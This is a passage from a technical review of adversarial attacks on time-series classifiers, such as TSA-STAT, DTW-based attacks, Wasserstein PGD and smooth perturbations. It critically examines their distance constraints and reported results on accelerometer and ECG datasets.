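Belkhouja and Doppa began with nine candidate features: mean, standard deviation, median, mode, interquartile range, skewness, kurtosis, RMS and autocorrelation, which measures how strongly a signal resembles a delayed copy of itself. Using part of the WISDM data, they first ran the attack with each feature on its own and checked whether the difference between the altered and original values shrank during the search. They removed features that did not converge properly and repeated the test with larger and larger combinations. They stopped at four features because more would have slowed the attack for little benefit. Each final set contained mean, standard deviation and RMS, plus either skewness or kurtosis.

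The test selects features that gradient descent can control, regardless of whether they distinguish walking from climbing stairs or must stay the same for the activity to stay the same. The median, for example, depends on only one or two of a channel's 200 readings at a time, so it provides little information for each gradient step, and a small change to the readings may not affect the mode at all. This makes both features hard to optimize, but they may still help to preserve the label.

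Autocorrelation changes smoothly with every reading, without such jumps. Belkhouja and Doppa don't explain why it was dropped. The random starting point may be the cause. It gives neighbouring readings unrelated coefficients, so the signal can start out jagged, and many coefficients must then change together to make it smooth again.

One of the four surviving features is largely redundant. Expanding the square in the definition of the variance gives

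σ² = (1/T) Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)² = (1/T) Σⱼ xⱼ² − μ² = RMS² − μ².

The root mean square (RMS) of a signal is √(μ² + σ²), where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Belkhouja and Doppa derive this identity in their appendix, where they extend a certificate for the mean to other features. If the mean and standard deviation each change by at most 0.1, the RMS can change by at most about 0.14, so a separate limit on the RMS matters only if it is smaller than that.

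That leaves three independent features per channel, or nine for a WISDM window. Even if the attacker must match all nine exactly, that gives nine equations in 600 unknowns, so she still has roughly 591 degrees of freedom.

### How often the attack succeeded

Belkhouja and Doppa tested TSA-STAT on nine datasets, including WISDM, HAPT (activities and postural transitions), three datasets of cricket gestures, and the pen movements of people writing letters. They computed every attack on one convolutional network. They then tested the resulting examples on that network, on two convolutional networks with different layers, and on versions of all three adversarially trained on FGSM, Carlini-Wagner or PGD examples. All attacks were targeted, with each class as the target in turn, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

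On WISDM and HAPT, at least 70% of the altered windows received the target label in most of these settings. Success was lower on Chlorine Concentration and on a dataset of synthetic control charts, and TSA-STAT did no better than FGSM on Chlorine Concentration. Using the l-infinity or the l2 norm across channels in the statistical loss made no difference. TSA-STAT also outperformed an attack by Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2020), which trains a second network to generate adversarial series and found none for many inputs and targets.

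Belkhouja and Doppa also test TSA-STAT on networks adversarially trained with FGSM or PGD examples. They argue that if FGSM or PGD were the stronger attack, this training would have protected the networks against TSA-STAT too. But the FGSM and PGD examples stayed within a norm limit below 0.4, whereas TSA-STAT has no norm limit and can change a reading much more. A network that withstands small changes won't necessarily withstand large ones, so the result doesn't show that TSA-STAT is stronger when all the attacks have the same limit.

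Belkhouja and Doppa also measured transfer to two recurrent networks, an LSTM (long short-term memory) and a GRU (gated recurrent unit), which read a window one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. The last column of the table gives the share of windows that would receive the target label if a network assigned labels at random.

| Dataset | Channels × steps | Classes | LSTM | GRU | Random label |
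|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine Concentration | 1 × 166 | 3 | 39% | 49% | 33% |
| Synthetic Control | 1 × 30 | 6 | 80% | 71% | 17% |
| Cylinder-Bell-Funnel | 1 × 128 | 3 | 89% | 87% | 33% |
| CricketX | 1 × 300 | 12 | 58% | 56% | 8% |
| CricketY | 1 × 300 | 12 | 58% | 53% | 8% |
| CricketZ | 1 × 300 | 12 | 57% | 55% | 8% |
| HAPT | 6 × 200 | 12 | 37% | 43% | 8% |
| WISDM | 3 × 200 | 6 | 50% | 41% | 17% |
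| Character Trajectories | 3 × 182 | 20 | 5.7% | 5.5% | 5% |

The raw percentages are hard to compare because the datasets have different numbers of classes. HAPT's 37% is more than four times its random rate, while Chlorine Concentration's 39% is barely above its own. On Character Trajectories, the attack on the recurrent networks did about as well as chance. Belkhouja and Doppa report that Carlini-Wagner attacks also transferred badly on that dataset, with at most 10% success, so the problem isn't limited to TSA-STAT. If any wrong label counts as a success, the success rate against the recurrent networks approaches 80% on most datasets.

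High transfer has two possible explanations. The networks may share a weakness that the altered signals exploit, or the altered signals may actually resemble the target class, in which case a good classifier should give them the target label. Success rates can't show which explanation is correct, because the examples would work on many networks in either case.

Belkhouja and Doppa support their claim that the true class survives partly with t-SNE, which maps signals in two dimensions so that similar ones appear close together. On maps of HAPT and WISDM data, the TSA-STAT examples lie at least as close to their originals as the PGD examples do. This is weak support because the maps show selected cases and t-SNE usually starts from Euclidean distances, which Belkhouja and Doppa reject as a measure for time series. They also find that adversarial training with TSA-STAT preserves accuracy better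 than training with the older attacks, which is indirect evidence that the examples keep their true class.

### The order of the readings

The mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and RMS depend on the values in a channel, but not on their order. For example, the readings (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0) rise to a peak and fall again. Rearranged as (3, 0, 2, 1, 2, 1), they jump up and down, but all five statistics stay the same.

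Lag-1 autocorrelation compares each reading with the next:

r₁ = Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)(xⱼ₊₁ − μ) / Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)².

The numerator sums over the five pairs of neighbouring readings, and the denominator sums over all six. With μ = 1.5, the denominator is 5.5 for both series. The numerator is 1.75 for the smooth series and −3.75 for the jagged one.

| Feature | (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 2, 1, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
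| Mean | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Skewness | 0 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| RMS | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.32 | −0.68 |

The second series would satisfy TSA-STAT's limits as a version of the first even if every εᵢ were zero. The median, mode and interquartile range also match. Autocorrelation was the only one of the nine original candidate statistics that could distinguish the two series, and it was not included in the final set.

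The same thing can happen to a real activity. In WISDM, the vertical axis peaks about every ten readings during walking and every five during jogging. Suppose we reorder a walking window so that its odd-numbered readings come first and its even-numbered readings follow, with each group kept in its original order. Each half of the new window runs through the original ten seconds at double speed, so the peaks come about every five readings. The new window has the rhythm of jogging and the amplitude of walking, but all the features that TSA-STAT protects are unchanged.

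A person probably could not move the way the rearranged signal implies, and "walking" is no longer clearly the right label. Limits on statistical features therefore do not guarantee that the label stays correct, which is the same objection Belkhouja and Doppa raised against norm limits. A norm limit would work better here because the rearrangement changes many readings by a large amount.

Limits on these features can protect orientation and intensity. A tight limit on the standard deviation stops an attacker from giving a standing window the energy of jogging. A tight limit on the mean stops her from making the phone appear to be on its side, and it would also catch the standing trace she raised from 9.8 to 10.8 m/s². The limits offer little protection where activities differ mainly in rhythm, such as walking and climbing stairs, or in the sequence of events, such as sitting down and standing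 up.

The limits can also be too strict. Turning the phone upside down changes the mean of the vertical channel from 9.8 to −9.8, even though the wearer is still standing. Tight limits on the mean would exclude that window from a test, although a wearer could easily produce it and a classifier should handle it.

### Constraining order as well

TSA-STAT's design allows features that depend on the order of the samples. Because autocorrelation is differentiable, a researcher could add a term to the statistical loss for its change at each lag she wants to protect. Several later methods use correlations or frequencies, but most of them constrain something other than the autocorrelation of the altered signal.

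Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, added a correlation penalty to an attack and varied whether it emphasised short or long delays. Across 128 single-channel datasets, the attack tended to succeed less often as the emphasis moved to longer delays. They concluded that the networks rely more on local detail than on the overall shape of a series, and then designed two penalties to exploit this. The first uses a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, to discourage slow waves in the perturbation. The second rewards a high cosine similarity between the original and altered series, meaning a small angle between them when each is treated as a vector.

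On a ResNet, the Fourier penalty barely changed the success rate (90.8%, up from 90.7%) but cut the average l2 distance of successful examples from 0.501 to 0.323. The cosine reward had almost no effect on either measure.

The Fourier penalty pushes the perturbation toward rapid changes, which can damage the signal's autocorrelation. Adding the 0.3 m/s² zigzag to the standing channel, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², lowers the lag-1 autocorrelation to about −0.9, whatever it was before. Adding it to the jogging channel changes the autocorrelation by less than 0.01. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* also restricts the slow part of the perturbation but does not constrain the spectrum of the altered signal.

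Cosine similarity is sensitive to the order of the readings. For the two six-reading series above, it is 13/19, or about 0.68, compared with 1 for an unchanged series. But it also drops when a walking pattern starts slightly later, so it lacks the tolerance for time shifts that made statistical features attractive.

*Fre-CW* (2025) adapts the Carlini-Wagner attack to forecasting, where the network predicts future values instead of a class. It converts the label sequences into frequencies and includes them in the loss, which helps the attacker steer the forecast toward a chosen shape but does not limit the spectrum of the altered input.

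*Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026) compares altered and real recordings of body movement by plotting their mean power spectra, which show how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. The comparison covers attacks on four classifiers and two datasets. The paper's attack adds less high-frequency movement than the alternatives, and its spectrum is close to the real one. But because the spectrum is an average, recordings with too much jitter could offset others with too little.

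Even an exact match of the spectrum would leave the attacker considerable freedom. The power spectrum carries the same information as the autocorrelation at all lags, if the calculation treats the window as a loop. For a channel of 200 readings, this information fixes 101 numbers, the strengths of the waves that make up the signal, but not the 99 numbers that describe how those waves line up in time. Shifting the waves against one another can flatten a sharp heartbeat into a low ripple. Kurtosis would help to catch that change because the extreme readings disappear, so features that ignore the order of the readings remain useful alongside a spectral limit.

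Reversing a window in time is harder to detect because it leaves the five statistics, the autocorrelation and the power spectrum unchanged. If someone sits down and then retraces the movement to stand up, their phone's accelerometer records the same values in reverse order. In HAPT, sitting down and standing up are separate classes, so a reversed accelerometer trace can satisfy all these constraints and still belong to a different class from the original.

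Constraints on order can also make attacks much less successful. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) studies classifiers that infer what people are doing from how their bodies disturb radio signals. Attacks constrained over time, across frequencies and between antennas succeeded substantially less often than unconstrained ones. The study applied these constraints together, so it does not isolate the effect of order, and radio measurements differ from acceleration. Still, the result suggests that some of TSA-STAT's success may depend on rearrangements that a stricter set of features would rule out.

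## Distances that allow for shifts in time

A norm limit penalises a harmless delay in someone's stride. TSA-STAT's five statistics allow the delay, but only because they ignore the order of the readings. Dynamic time warping (DTW), which dates from speech recognition research in the 1970s, keeps the readings in order but can stretch or compress time before comparing them. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) compares the norm and DTW distances using two series of the same shape. A small shift raises the norm distance between them from 0.2 to 1.4, while the DTW distance stays at 0.2.

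### How DTW aligns two signals

Let X and Y be single-channel signals with T readings each. An alignment path is a list of pairs (i, j) that match reading i of X with reading j of Y. The path starts at (1, 1), ends at (T, T), and moves forward at each step by one reading in X, in Y or in both. It therefore skips no reading, but it can match one reading with several in the other signal.

Each pair has a cost d, here the squared difference between the two readings. The DTW distance is the total cost of the cheapest path. There are far too many paths to try them all, so the usual algorithm fills in a cost matrix, in which C(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i readings of X with the first j readings of Y:

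C(i, j) = d(Xᵢ, Yⱼ) + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) }.

The three terms in braces are the three cells from which a path can arrive. The last cell, C(T, T), is the DTW distance.

Take X = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and Y = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which have the same peak one step apart. They differ by 1 at two time steps, so their squared Euclidean distance is 2. The cost matrix is:

| | Y₁ = 0 | Y₂ = 1 | Y₃ = 0 | Y₄ = 0 | Y₅ = 0 |
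|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ = 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₃ = 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| X₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| X₅ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | **0** | **0** |

For the cell where the two peaks meet, X₃ and Y₂, the squared difference is (1 − 1)² = 0. The neighbouring cells contain 1, 1 and 0, and adding the smallest of these gives a total of 0. The bold cells mark a path with a total of 0, so the DTW distance is 0.

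The diagonal path (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on matches each reading with the one at the same time step, and summing d along it gives the squared Euclidean distance. For signals with several channels, all channels usually share one path, and d compares all the readings at one time step with all the readings at another. A variant gives each channel its own path, which could move the peak on a phone's vertical axis without moving the matching peak on its forward axis.

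### An attack along a random path

*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) presents DTW-AR (Dynamic Time Warping for Adversarial Robustness), an attack based on the DTW distance. The attacker looks for a signal X′ that lies within a DTW distance ε of the original signal X and receives a chosen wrong label t.

Gradient descent on the DTW distance plus the Carlini-Wagner label loss is difficult because the optimal path can switch abruptly as X′ changes, and the gradient is undefined at the switch. Soft-DTW, an existing approximation, avoids this by replacing the minimum with a smooth function, but it still fills in the whole matrix. For a WISDM window of 200 time steps, that is 40,000 cells at every step of the search, or 200 million over 5,000 steps.

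DTW-AR instead picks a path P at random before the search begins and adds up the cost along that path alone:

dist_P(X, X′) = Σ d(Xᵢ, X′ⱼ), over all pairs (i, j) in P.

When both series have 200 time steps, an alignment path has at most 399 pairs. The dynamic time warping (DTW) distance is the minimum cost over all paths, so it is never larger than dist_P, the cost along a given path P. If the attacker keeps dist_P below ε, the DTW distance is also below ε.

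The choice of path also determines what kind of adversarial example the attack produces. Lowering dist_P moves each reading of X′ toward its partners in X, so the whole signal moves toward a warped copy of the original. With X = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the path marked in the matrix moves X′ toward (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), where the peak comes one step early, and the mirror image of that path moves X′ toward (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), where the peak comes one step late. According to Belkhouja and colleagues, an attack that always used the path with the smallest distance would find only one example per signal.

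The full loss is

L = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(X′)ᵢ − Z(X′)ₜ , ρ ) + α₁ · dist_P(X, X′) − α₂ · dist_diag(X, X′),

where Z(X′)ᵢ is again the logit for class i. The floor ρ is −5, so the attacker seeks a lead of five logits for the target label, which makes it about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. The last term subtracts the distance along the diagonal. It steers the search toward signals that are far from X in Euclidean terms, where attacks with a norm limit would not look. Belkhouja and colleagues found that this term helped the attack against networks adversarially trained on norm-limited examples.

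They set both weights, α₁ and α₂, to 0.5, and equal weights can cancel the pull toward the original. Suppose the path moves the peak one step earlier and X′ is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The two distance terms then add up to −1. If the peak becomes ten times taller, X′ is (0, 10, 0, 0, 0). With squared differences, the terms fall to −10, which counts as an improvement in the search, although the DTW distance has risen from 0 to 81. With absolute differences, they stay at −1 while the DTW distance rises to 9. Choosing α₂ smaller than α₁ would restore the pull. A final check against ε would also catch such cases, but the published algorithm has none and the paper gives no value for ε, so it is unclear how close the examples stayed to the originals.

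Belkhouja and colleagues also claim that fixing the path loses nothing, because the search changes X′ until the random path has the lowest cost. Their plots for ECG200, a heartbeat dataset, show the random path and the lowest-cost path converging. But the two do not always converge. Let X be (0, 1, 0) and let the random path match both the second and the third reading of X with the second reading of X′. The signal that minimises the cost along this path is (0, ½, 0), at a cost of ½, but the diagonal path costs only ¼. The random path still gives an upper bound, though not always a tight one.

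*Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) trains classifiers with a global alignment kernel, which combines all alignment paths instead of choosing one.

### Success rates and running times

The main experiments use five multi-channel datasets from the UCR collection: AtrialFibrillation, Epilepsy, ERing, Heartbeat and RacketSports. The signals range from 30 time steps and 6 channels in RacketSports to 405 time steps and 61 channels in Heartbeat. In the white-box setting, DTW-AR found an adversarial example for every signal and every target label.

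Belkhouja and colleagues then tried the examples on other types of network, without querying them. The table gives results for an LSTM and a transformer, a network that relates every time step to every other. "Accuracy" is the share of unaltered signals that the network labels correctly. "Fooled" is the share of altered signals that receive the target label. The table gives this share first for ordinary training and then for adversarial training with PGD.

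| Dataset | LSTM accuracy | LSTM fooled | LSTM fooled, PGD-trained | Transformer accuracy | Transformer fooled | Transformer fooled, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 26% | 97% | 93% | 22% | 95% | 95% |
| Epilepsy | 61% | 89% | 75% | 61% | 85% | 65% |
| ERing | 74% | 98% | 91% | 38% | 73% | 69% |
| Heartbeat | 73% | 65% | 55% | 71% | 91% | 85% |
| RacketSports | 86% | 91% | 85% | 66% | 73% | 66% |

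The most informative row is RacketSports, where the LSTM was accurate on clean data but still assigned the target label to 91% of the altered signals. The AtrialFibrillation row is not very informative, because both networks misclassified most of the clean signals. On some other datasets in the collection, no more than half the examples succeeded against certain networks, though the older attacks did no better there.

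These transfer rates are much higher than those Belkhouja and Doppa reported for TSA-STAT against recurrent networks, but the datasets differ, so the rates don't show which attack transfers better. The comparison with PGD training has the same weakness as the one in the TSA-STAT experiments. The PGD examples used in training stayed within a norm limit below 1, and DTW-AR's last loss term pushes its examples away from that region.

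Another result suggests that the attack depends on more than timing. Belkhouja and colleagues used an existing resampling method that deletes a random share of the readings and stretches the rest back to the original length. On the Epilepsy dataset, networks trained on such warped signals correctly labelled 90% of them but only 26% of DTW-AR examples. On Heartbeat, the figures were 68% and 20%. A DTW limit also allows changes in the height of the signal, and those changes, which the attack chooses using gradients, probably cause much of the drop in accuracy.

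To test whether different paths give different examples, Belkhouja and colleagues attacked the same signal along several paths and counted two results as the same if the distance between them was within a threshold. With an l2 threshold of 0.1, between 87% and 93% of the examples differed from all the others. That threshold is easy to exceed because a Heartbeat signal contains 24,705 numbers, so two examples can count as different even when their readings differ by less than 0.001 on average.

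Each step of DTW-AR ran orders of magnitude faster than a step that computed DTW in full, even when the full computation used accelerated versions of the algorithm. The Carlini-Wagner attack was faster still. On one graphics processor, the two attacks took 1.2 to 28.3 minutes to create a single example, depending on the dataset. At these speeds, a researcher could test a few hundred windows but would need much more hardware to create examples for a large training set.

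### Is a larger set of signals more realistic?

Belkhouja and colleagues' main theoretical argument for DTW is that it allows every signal within ε of X by the Euclidean measure, and usually others as well. The diagonal is one of the paths over which DTW takes its minimum, so the DTW distance can't exceed the squared Euclidean distance. They conclude that DTW has "an appropriate bias for the time-series domain". Liu and colleagues give the same argument as a reason why attacks based on DTW are more effective.

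A larger set gives an attacker more signals to choose from, but it doesn't make them more realistic. The set of all possible signals is even larger, and most of them are noise. Containing the Euclidean set is even a disadvantage for DTW here, because if the Euclidean set around a walking window includes a signal from another class, the DTW set with the same ε includes it too.

The theorem also needs two corrections. First, it states that the DTW set is strictly larger for every signal, but the two sets are equal for a perfectly flat signal. Each reading of X′ must be matched to a reading of the original signal, and those all have the same value, so warping cannot reduce the distance. For someone standing still, whose trace is almost flat, a DTW limit is nearly the same as a Euclidean one. Second, the cost d must be a squared difference. Belkhouja and colleagues use unsquared norms in describing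 their experiments, and the containment can then fail. For example, adding 0.1 to each of 100 flat readings gives a squared Euclidean distance of 1 but a DTW distance of 10 when the differences are not squared.

Some of the signals that DTW adds are harmless shifts, like the peak that comes one step early, but others change how long a peak lasts. For example, the DTW distance between (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) is also 0, although the peak lasts three times as long in the second signal. DTW can match the single 1 in the first signal to all three 1s in the second, and the last 0 in the second to the remaining three 0s in the first. In general, two signals have a DTW distance of 0 whenever they become identical after each run of repeated values is reduced to one value. The order, height and number of their peaks are then the same, but the durations can differ.

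Losing this timing information is a serious problem for heart traces. The main spike of a heartbeat, the QRS complex, normally lasts less than about 120 milliseconds, and a wider one can show that the electrical signal is taking an abnormal route through the heart. An attacker could widen a normal complex with almost no increase in DTW distance, because DTW can stretch the original complex to match and shorten the flat sections on either side. If the classifier then changed its answer from normal to abnormal, the new answer might well be correct.

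Activity recognition has fewer problems of this kind. On the vertical axis, a ten-second WISDM window holds about 20 peaks in walking and about 40 in jogging, and no alignment can remove that difference. A limit on DTW distance would therefore reject the rearranged walking window that satisfied all of TSA-STAT's limits. A limit on the mean would catch the widened peak that DTW misses, since the mean of (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) is three times that of (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A tester could reasonably use both limits.

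A better argument for DTW is that it needs a smaller ε. If harmless shifts add almost nothing to the distance, the tester can lower ε and still include them, and fewer signals of other classes will fall within the limit. This works only if DTW places signals of the same class close together. As evidence that it does, Belkhouja and colleagues present two-dimensional maps of synthetic control charts, on which the classes form cleaner clusters under DTW than under the Euclidean distance.

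Their own comparison of classifiers included a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test signal the label of the closest training signal. Under DTW, its accuracy was 38% on AtrialFibrillation, 56% on Epilepsy, 63% on Heartbeat, 75% on RacketSports and 85% on ERing. On four of the five datasets, at least a quarter of the test signals therefore had a nearest neighbour from another class. The Epilepsy result looks low, given that a convolutional network reached 95% on the same dataset, and combining the channels differently might raise it. The nearest neighbour may also be much farther away than a sensible ε would allow. Even so, these results don't support treating DTW closeness as proof of a shared label.

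DTW also makes it harder to choose a safe limit from the gap between classes. The usual limit of half the gap relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and DTW violates this rule. For example, with A = (0, 1, 1, 1, 2), B = (0, 1, 2, 2, 2) and C = (0, 2, 2, 2, 2), the DTW distance is 0 from A to B, 1 from B to C, and 3 from A to C. If A and C belong to different classes, a limit of 1 is less than half the gap between them, but B is within that limit of both.

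### Limiting how far time can stretch

The standard remedy for such cases is a band, usually named after Sakoe and Chiba, that allows two readings to be matched only if they are at most w time steps apart. With w = 1, moving the peak by one step still gives a distance of 0, but the threefold peak now gives a distance of 1, because its last reading is two steps from the only 1 in the other signal. For WISDM, a band of w = 4 would let a stride shift by up to a fifth of a second.

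A band limits the distance that any part of a signal can move, but it doesn't distinguish a shift from a stretch of the same size. With w = 1, widening the peak from one reading to two adds nothing to the distance. At 125 readings per second, a normal QRS complex of 80 milliseconds spans 10 readings, and an abnormal one of 128 milliseconds spans 16. If the complex widens equally in both directions, each edge moves by three readings, so a band of w = 3, or 24 milliseconds, allows the change from normal to abnormal. A tester working with heart traces would need an additional limit on duration.

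Belkhouja and colleagues noticed that random paths passing close to the corners of the matrix, far from the diagonal, produced signals unlike the original, so they excluded those regions when sampling paths for DTW-AR. This works like a loose band, but they give no maximum offset in time steps, so a reader can't tell whether a peak could move by a tenth of a second or by several seconds. They used DTW with an explicit band only for timing comparisons and nearest-neighbour tests.

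The width of the band also affects what a defender can guarantee. Liu and colleagues derive what they describe as the first certificate under DTW, for detectors that flag abnormal stretches of sensor data. They add random noise to many copies of a window, take a percentile of the detector's scores, and get a radius r such that the decision holds with high probability for every signal within l2 distance r. To extend this guarantee to DTW, they draw an envelope around the signal from its highest and lowest values within w steps of each reading. Their method can't rule out that a signal inside the envelope is a warped copy of the original, so the certified DTW distance is 0 unless r reaches the envelope's farthest point.

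This requirement is hard to meet for vigorous movement. If a WISDM window can differ from its envelope by 1 m/s² at each of its 600 readings, r must exceed √600, or about 24.5. A wider band makes the envelope larger and the guarantee weaker. Under DTW attacks, Liu and colleagues' detectors scored up to 18.7% higher than those with a norm certificate on F1, which reflects both missed anomalies and false alarms.

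DTW does not keep a signal smooth, even with a band that limits the time shift. When one original reading is matched to several adversarial readings, the attack pulls them all toward the same value, which can leave a flat step in the middle of a movement. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) still lists smoothness and dependence over time among the open problems for attacks on time series.

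### Signals as mass spread over time

The DTW distance does not increase when a peak moves within the band, however far it goes. The Wasserstein distance treats the peak as mass and increases in proportion to how far it moves. It is the sum of the absolute running totals of the differences between two signals. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou) uses this distance to limit how much an attack can change a signal.

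The table compares (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) with four altered versions under each measure.

| Altered signal | Change | Squared Euclidean | DTW | DTW, w = 1 | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | Peak one step later | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | Peak two steps later | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) | Peak three times as long | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | Second peak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

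The Euclidean distance is smaller for adding a whole second peak than for moving the first one by a single step. The Wasserstein distance ranks these cases more sensibly and is largest for the longer peak. But that value is partly an artifact of the formula. The longer peak contains two units of mass that the original signal lacks, and they stay in the running total until the end of the window. As a result, an extra spike adds 96 times as much distance at the start of a 96-step heartbeat as at the end. Accelerometer readings can also be negative, which makes no sense if they are treated as amounts of mass.

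The attack, Wasserstein projected gradient descent, follows the steps of PGD with a different projection:

1. Take a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss.
2. Clip every reading to within an l-infinity limit of the original.
3. If the result is still too far away by the Wasserstein distance, reduce that distance by gradient descent until it falls within the limit, or give up after a fixed number of steps.

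The third step finds an allowed signal, though not necessarily the nearest one. The second step, clipping, gives the third a better starting point. When Wang and colleagues left out clipping, the attack generally succeeded less often, and in the example they plot, the altered heartbeat was easier to notice at the same Wasserstein distance.

The attack, which was untargeted, was tested on heartbeat datasets from the UCR archive against four types of network. Its highest success rates were 100% on ECG5000, 74% on ECGFiveDays and 62% on ECG200. ECG5000 has five classes, while the other two datasets have only two, so the attacker has fewer wrong labels to reach on those.

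On the two-class datasets, success rose at first as the limits grew and then fell. An ideal attack would never do worse with a looser limit, because everything it could find before is still allowed. The search must therefore have become less effective as the set of permitted signals grew, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

Their comparison with ordinary PGD has a similar problem. To make it fair, they set PGD's l-infinity limit to the largest single change in any of the Wasserstein examples. The Wasserstein attack succeeded more often in most settings. But all of its examples also lie within PGD's limit, so a perfect search under that limit would have succeeded at least as often. The Wasserstein attack's higher success rate is therefore due to a weakness in how PGD searched, not an advantage of the Wasserstein set.

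Anyone reproducing the attack will also need to check the units of the Wasserstein distance. In one setting, the distance is 0.01 and the largest change to any single reading is 0.2. Under the printed formula, a change of 0.2 in one reading gives a distance of at least 0.2, so the distance must have been rescaled in the experiments, perhaps by averaging over the time steps.

Wang and colleagues judged their examples more natural than PGD's based on three randomly selected plots. In a later study with medical readers, Wessell found no significant difference between the Wasserstein distance and the norms.

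The method works only on single-channel signals because its simple formula does not extend to several channels. Wang and colleagues suggest that a multi-channel version could assume normally distributed inputs, for which another formula exists. Adding up a separate distance for each axis of an accelerometer would be easier, but it would let an attacker move the vertical peak of a stride forward and the horizontal peak back while keeping the total distance small.

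## Limits on smoothness, frequency and location

A perturbed signal can stay within a norm or DTW limit and still show corners and jitter that a human body would not produce. Some attacks therefore limit how abruptly the perturbation changes from one reading to the next, which frequencies it contains, or where in the window it falls. Their designers agree that standard perturbations look unrealistic when plotted, but disagree about which features make them look that way.

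### Where the square waves come from

FGSM changes each reading by either +ε or −ε. Where the gradient keeps its sign over several readings, the perturbation is flat, and where the sign flips, it jumps by 2ε. Long runs of one sign produce a square wave, and a sign that flips at every reading produces a sawtooth. BIM and PGD take smaller steps, so the change to a reading can end up anywhere between −ε and ε. But if the gradient for that reading points the same way at most steps, the change reaches the limit and stays there. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, plot a heart trace altered by PGD and point out square waves that a physician would probably recognise as artificial.

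Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, attribute the sawtooth patterns in BIM's perturbations to its clipping step. Clipping can't be the only cause, because their plots also show sawtooth patterns from an attack that does not clip, and fainter ones from the Carlini-Wagner attack. None of these attacks includes a term that links a reading to its neighbours, so when the network's gradient differs sharply between one reading and the next, the perturbation does too.

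Norms don't register this. The perturbations (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) both have an l-infinity norm of 0.1 and an l2 norm of 0.2. Total variation, the sum of the absolute changes between neighbouring values, separates them:

TV(δ) = Σₜ |δₜ₊₁ − δₜ|.

The first perturbation makes three jumps of 0.2, for a total variation of 0.6. The second makes none, so its total variation is 0.

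### A penalty on jumps

Pialla and colleagues introduced the smooth gradient method (SGM) in *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks* (2022). It adds total variation to the attacker's loss and searches by gradient descent, from a random start, for the perturbation δ that minimises

−μ · D_KL( f(X), f(X + δ) ) + α‖δ‖₂ + λ Σₜ |δₜ₊₁ − δₜ|.

Here f gives the network's class probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far those probabilities have moved from the ones for the original series, and the minus sign means that minimising this term increases the divergence. The second term keeps the perturbation small. The third is a fused lasso penalty, which favours solutions whose neighbouring values are equal. Pialla and colleagues set all three weights to 1 by default. With λ = 0, the attack becomes their gradient method (GM), which has no smoothing. *SWAP*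 (2023) later adapted GM's divergence to target the class with the second-highest logit.

Pialla and colleagues attacked InceptionTime, a set of five convolutional networks, on all 128 single-channel datasets in the 2018 version of the UCR archive. SGM succeeded about as often as BIM with ε = 0.1, and its perturbations had a smaller l2 norm on most datasets. SGM did slightly better than the Carlini-Wagner attack, but Pialla and colleagues fixed that attack's constant c at 1, whereas Carlini and Wagner search for a good value.

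GM succeeded more often than SGM on almost every dataset, which suggests that jumps help mislead the network. On the two datasets where Pialla and colleagues varied λ, a heavier penalty led to fewer successes. They also found that smooth perturbations were often not enough on some datasets, such as those with smooth series or clearly distinct classes.

To compare smoothness, they averaged the squared second differences, which show how much the slope changes at each step:

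s(x) = 1/(T − 1) · Σₜ (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)².

A straight line scores 0, and lower scores mean smoother perturbations. SGM ranked as the smoothest attack and BIM as the roughest, and a small trained detector had the most trouble with SGM's examples. But the score also depends on size. Halving a perturbation's amplitude divides its score by four, so a faint sawtooth can rank as smoother than a large, gentle wave. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a study of images, found no established measure of smoothness for perturbations and proposed one based on how much a perturbation changes when a filter smooths it.

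In one plotted example, SGM's perturbation was the only one that Pialla and colleagues could not see in the altered series, although it had the largest l2 norm. A large, smooth change can be hard to see and still alter the class, so they checked about twenty datasets with a nearest-neighbour classifier under DTW. On most of them, the majority of altered series kept their label. On three, including one of eye movements and one of pedestrian counts, the classifier put every altered series in a single class, and Pialla and colleagues concluded that the true class had changed. The attack may instead have moved the series far from all real data. A nearest-neighbour classifier always returns a label, and one class may have been the least distant.

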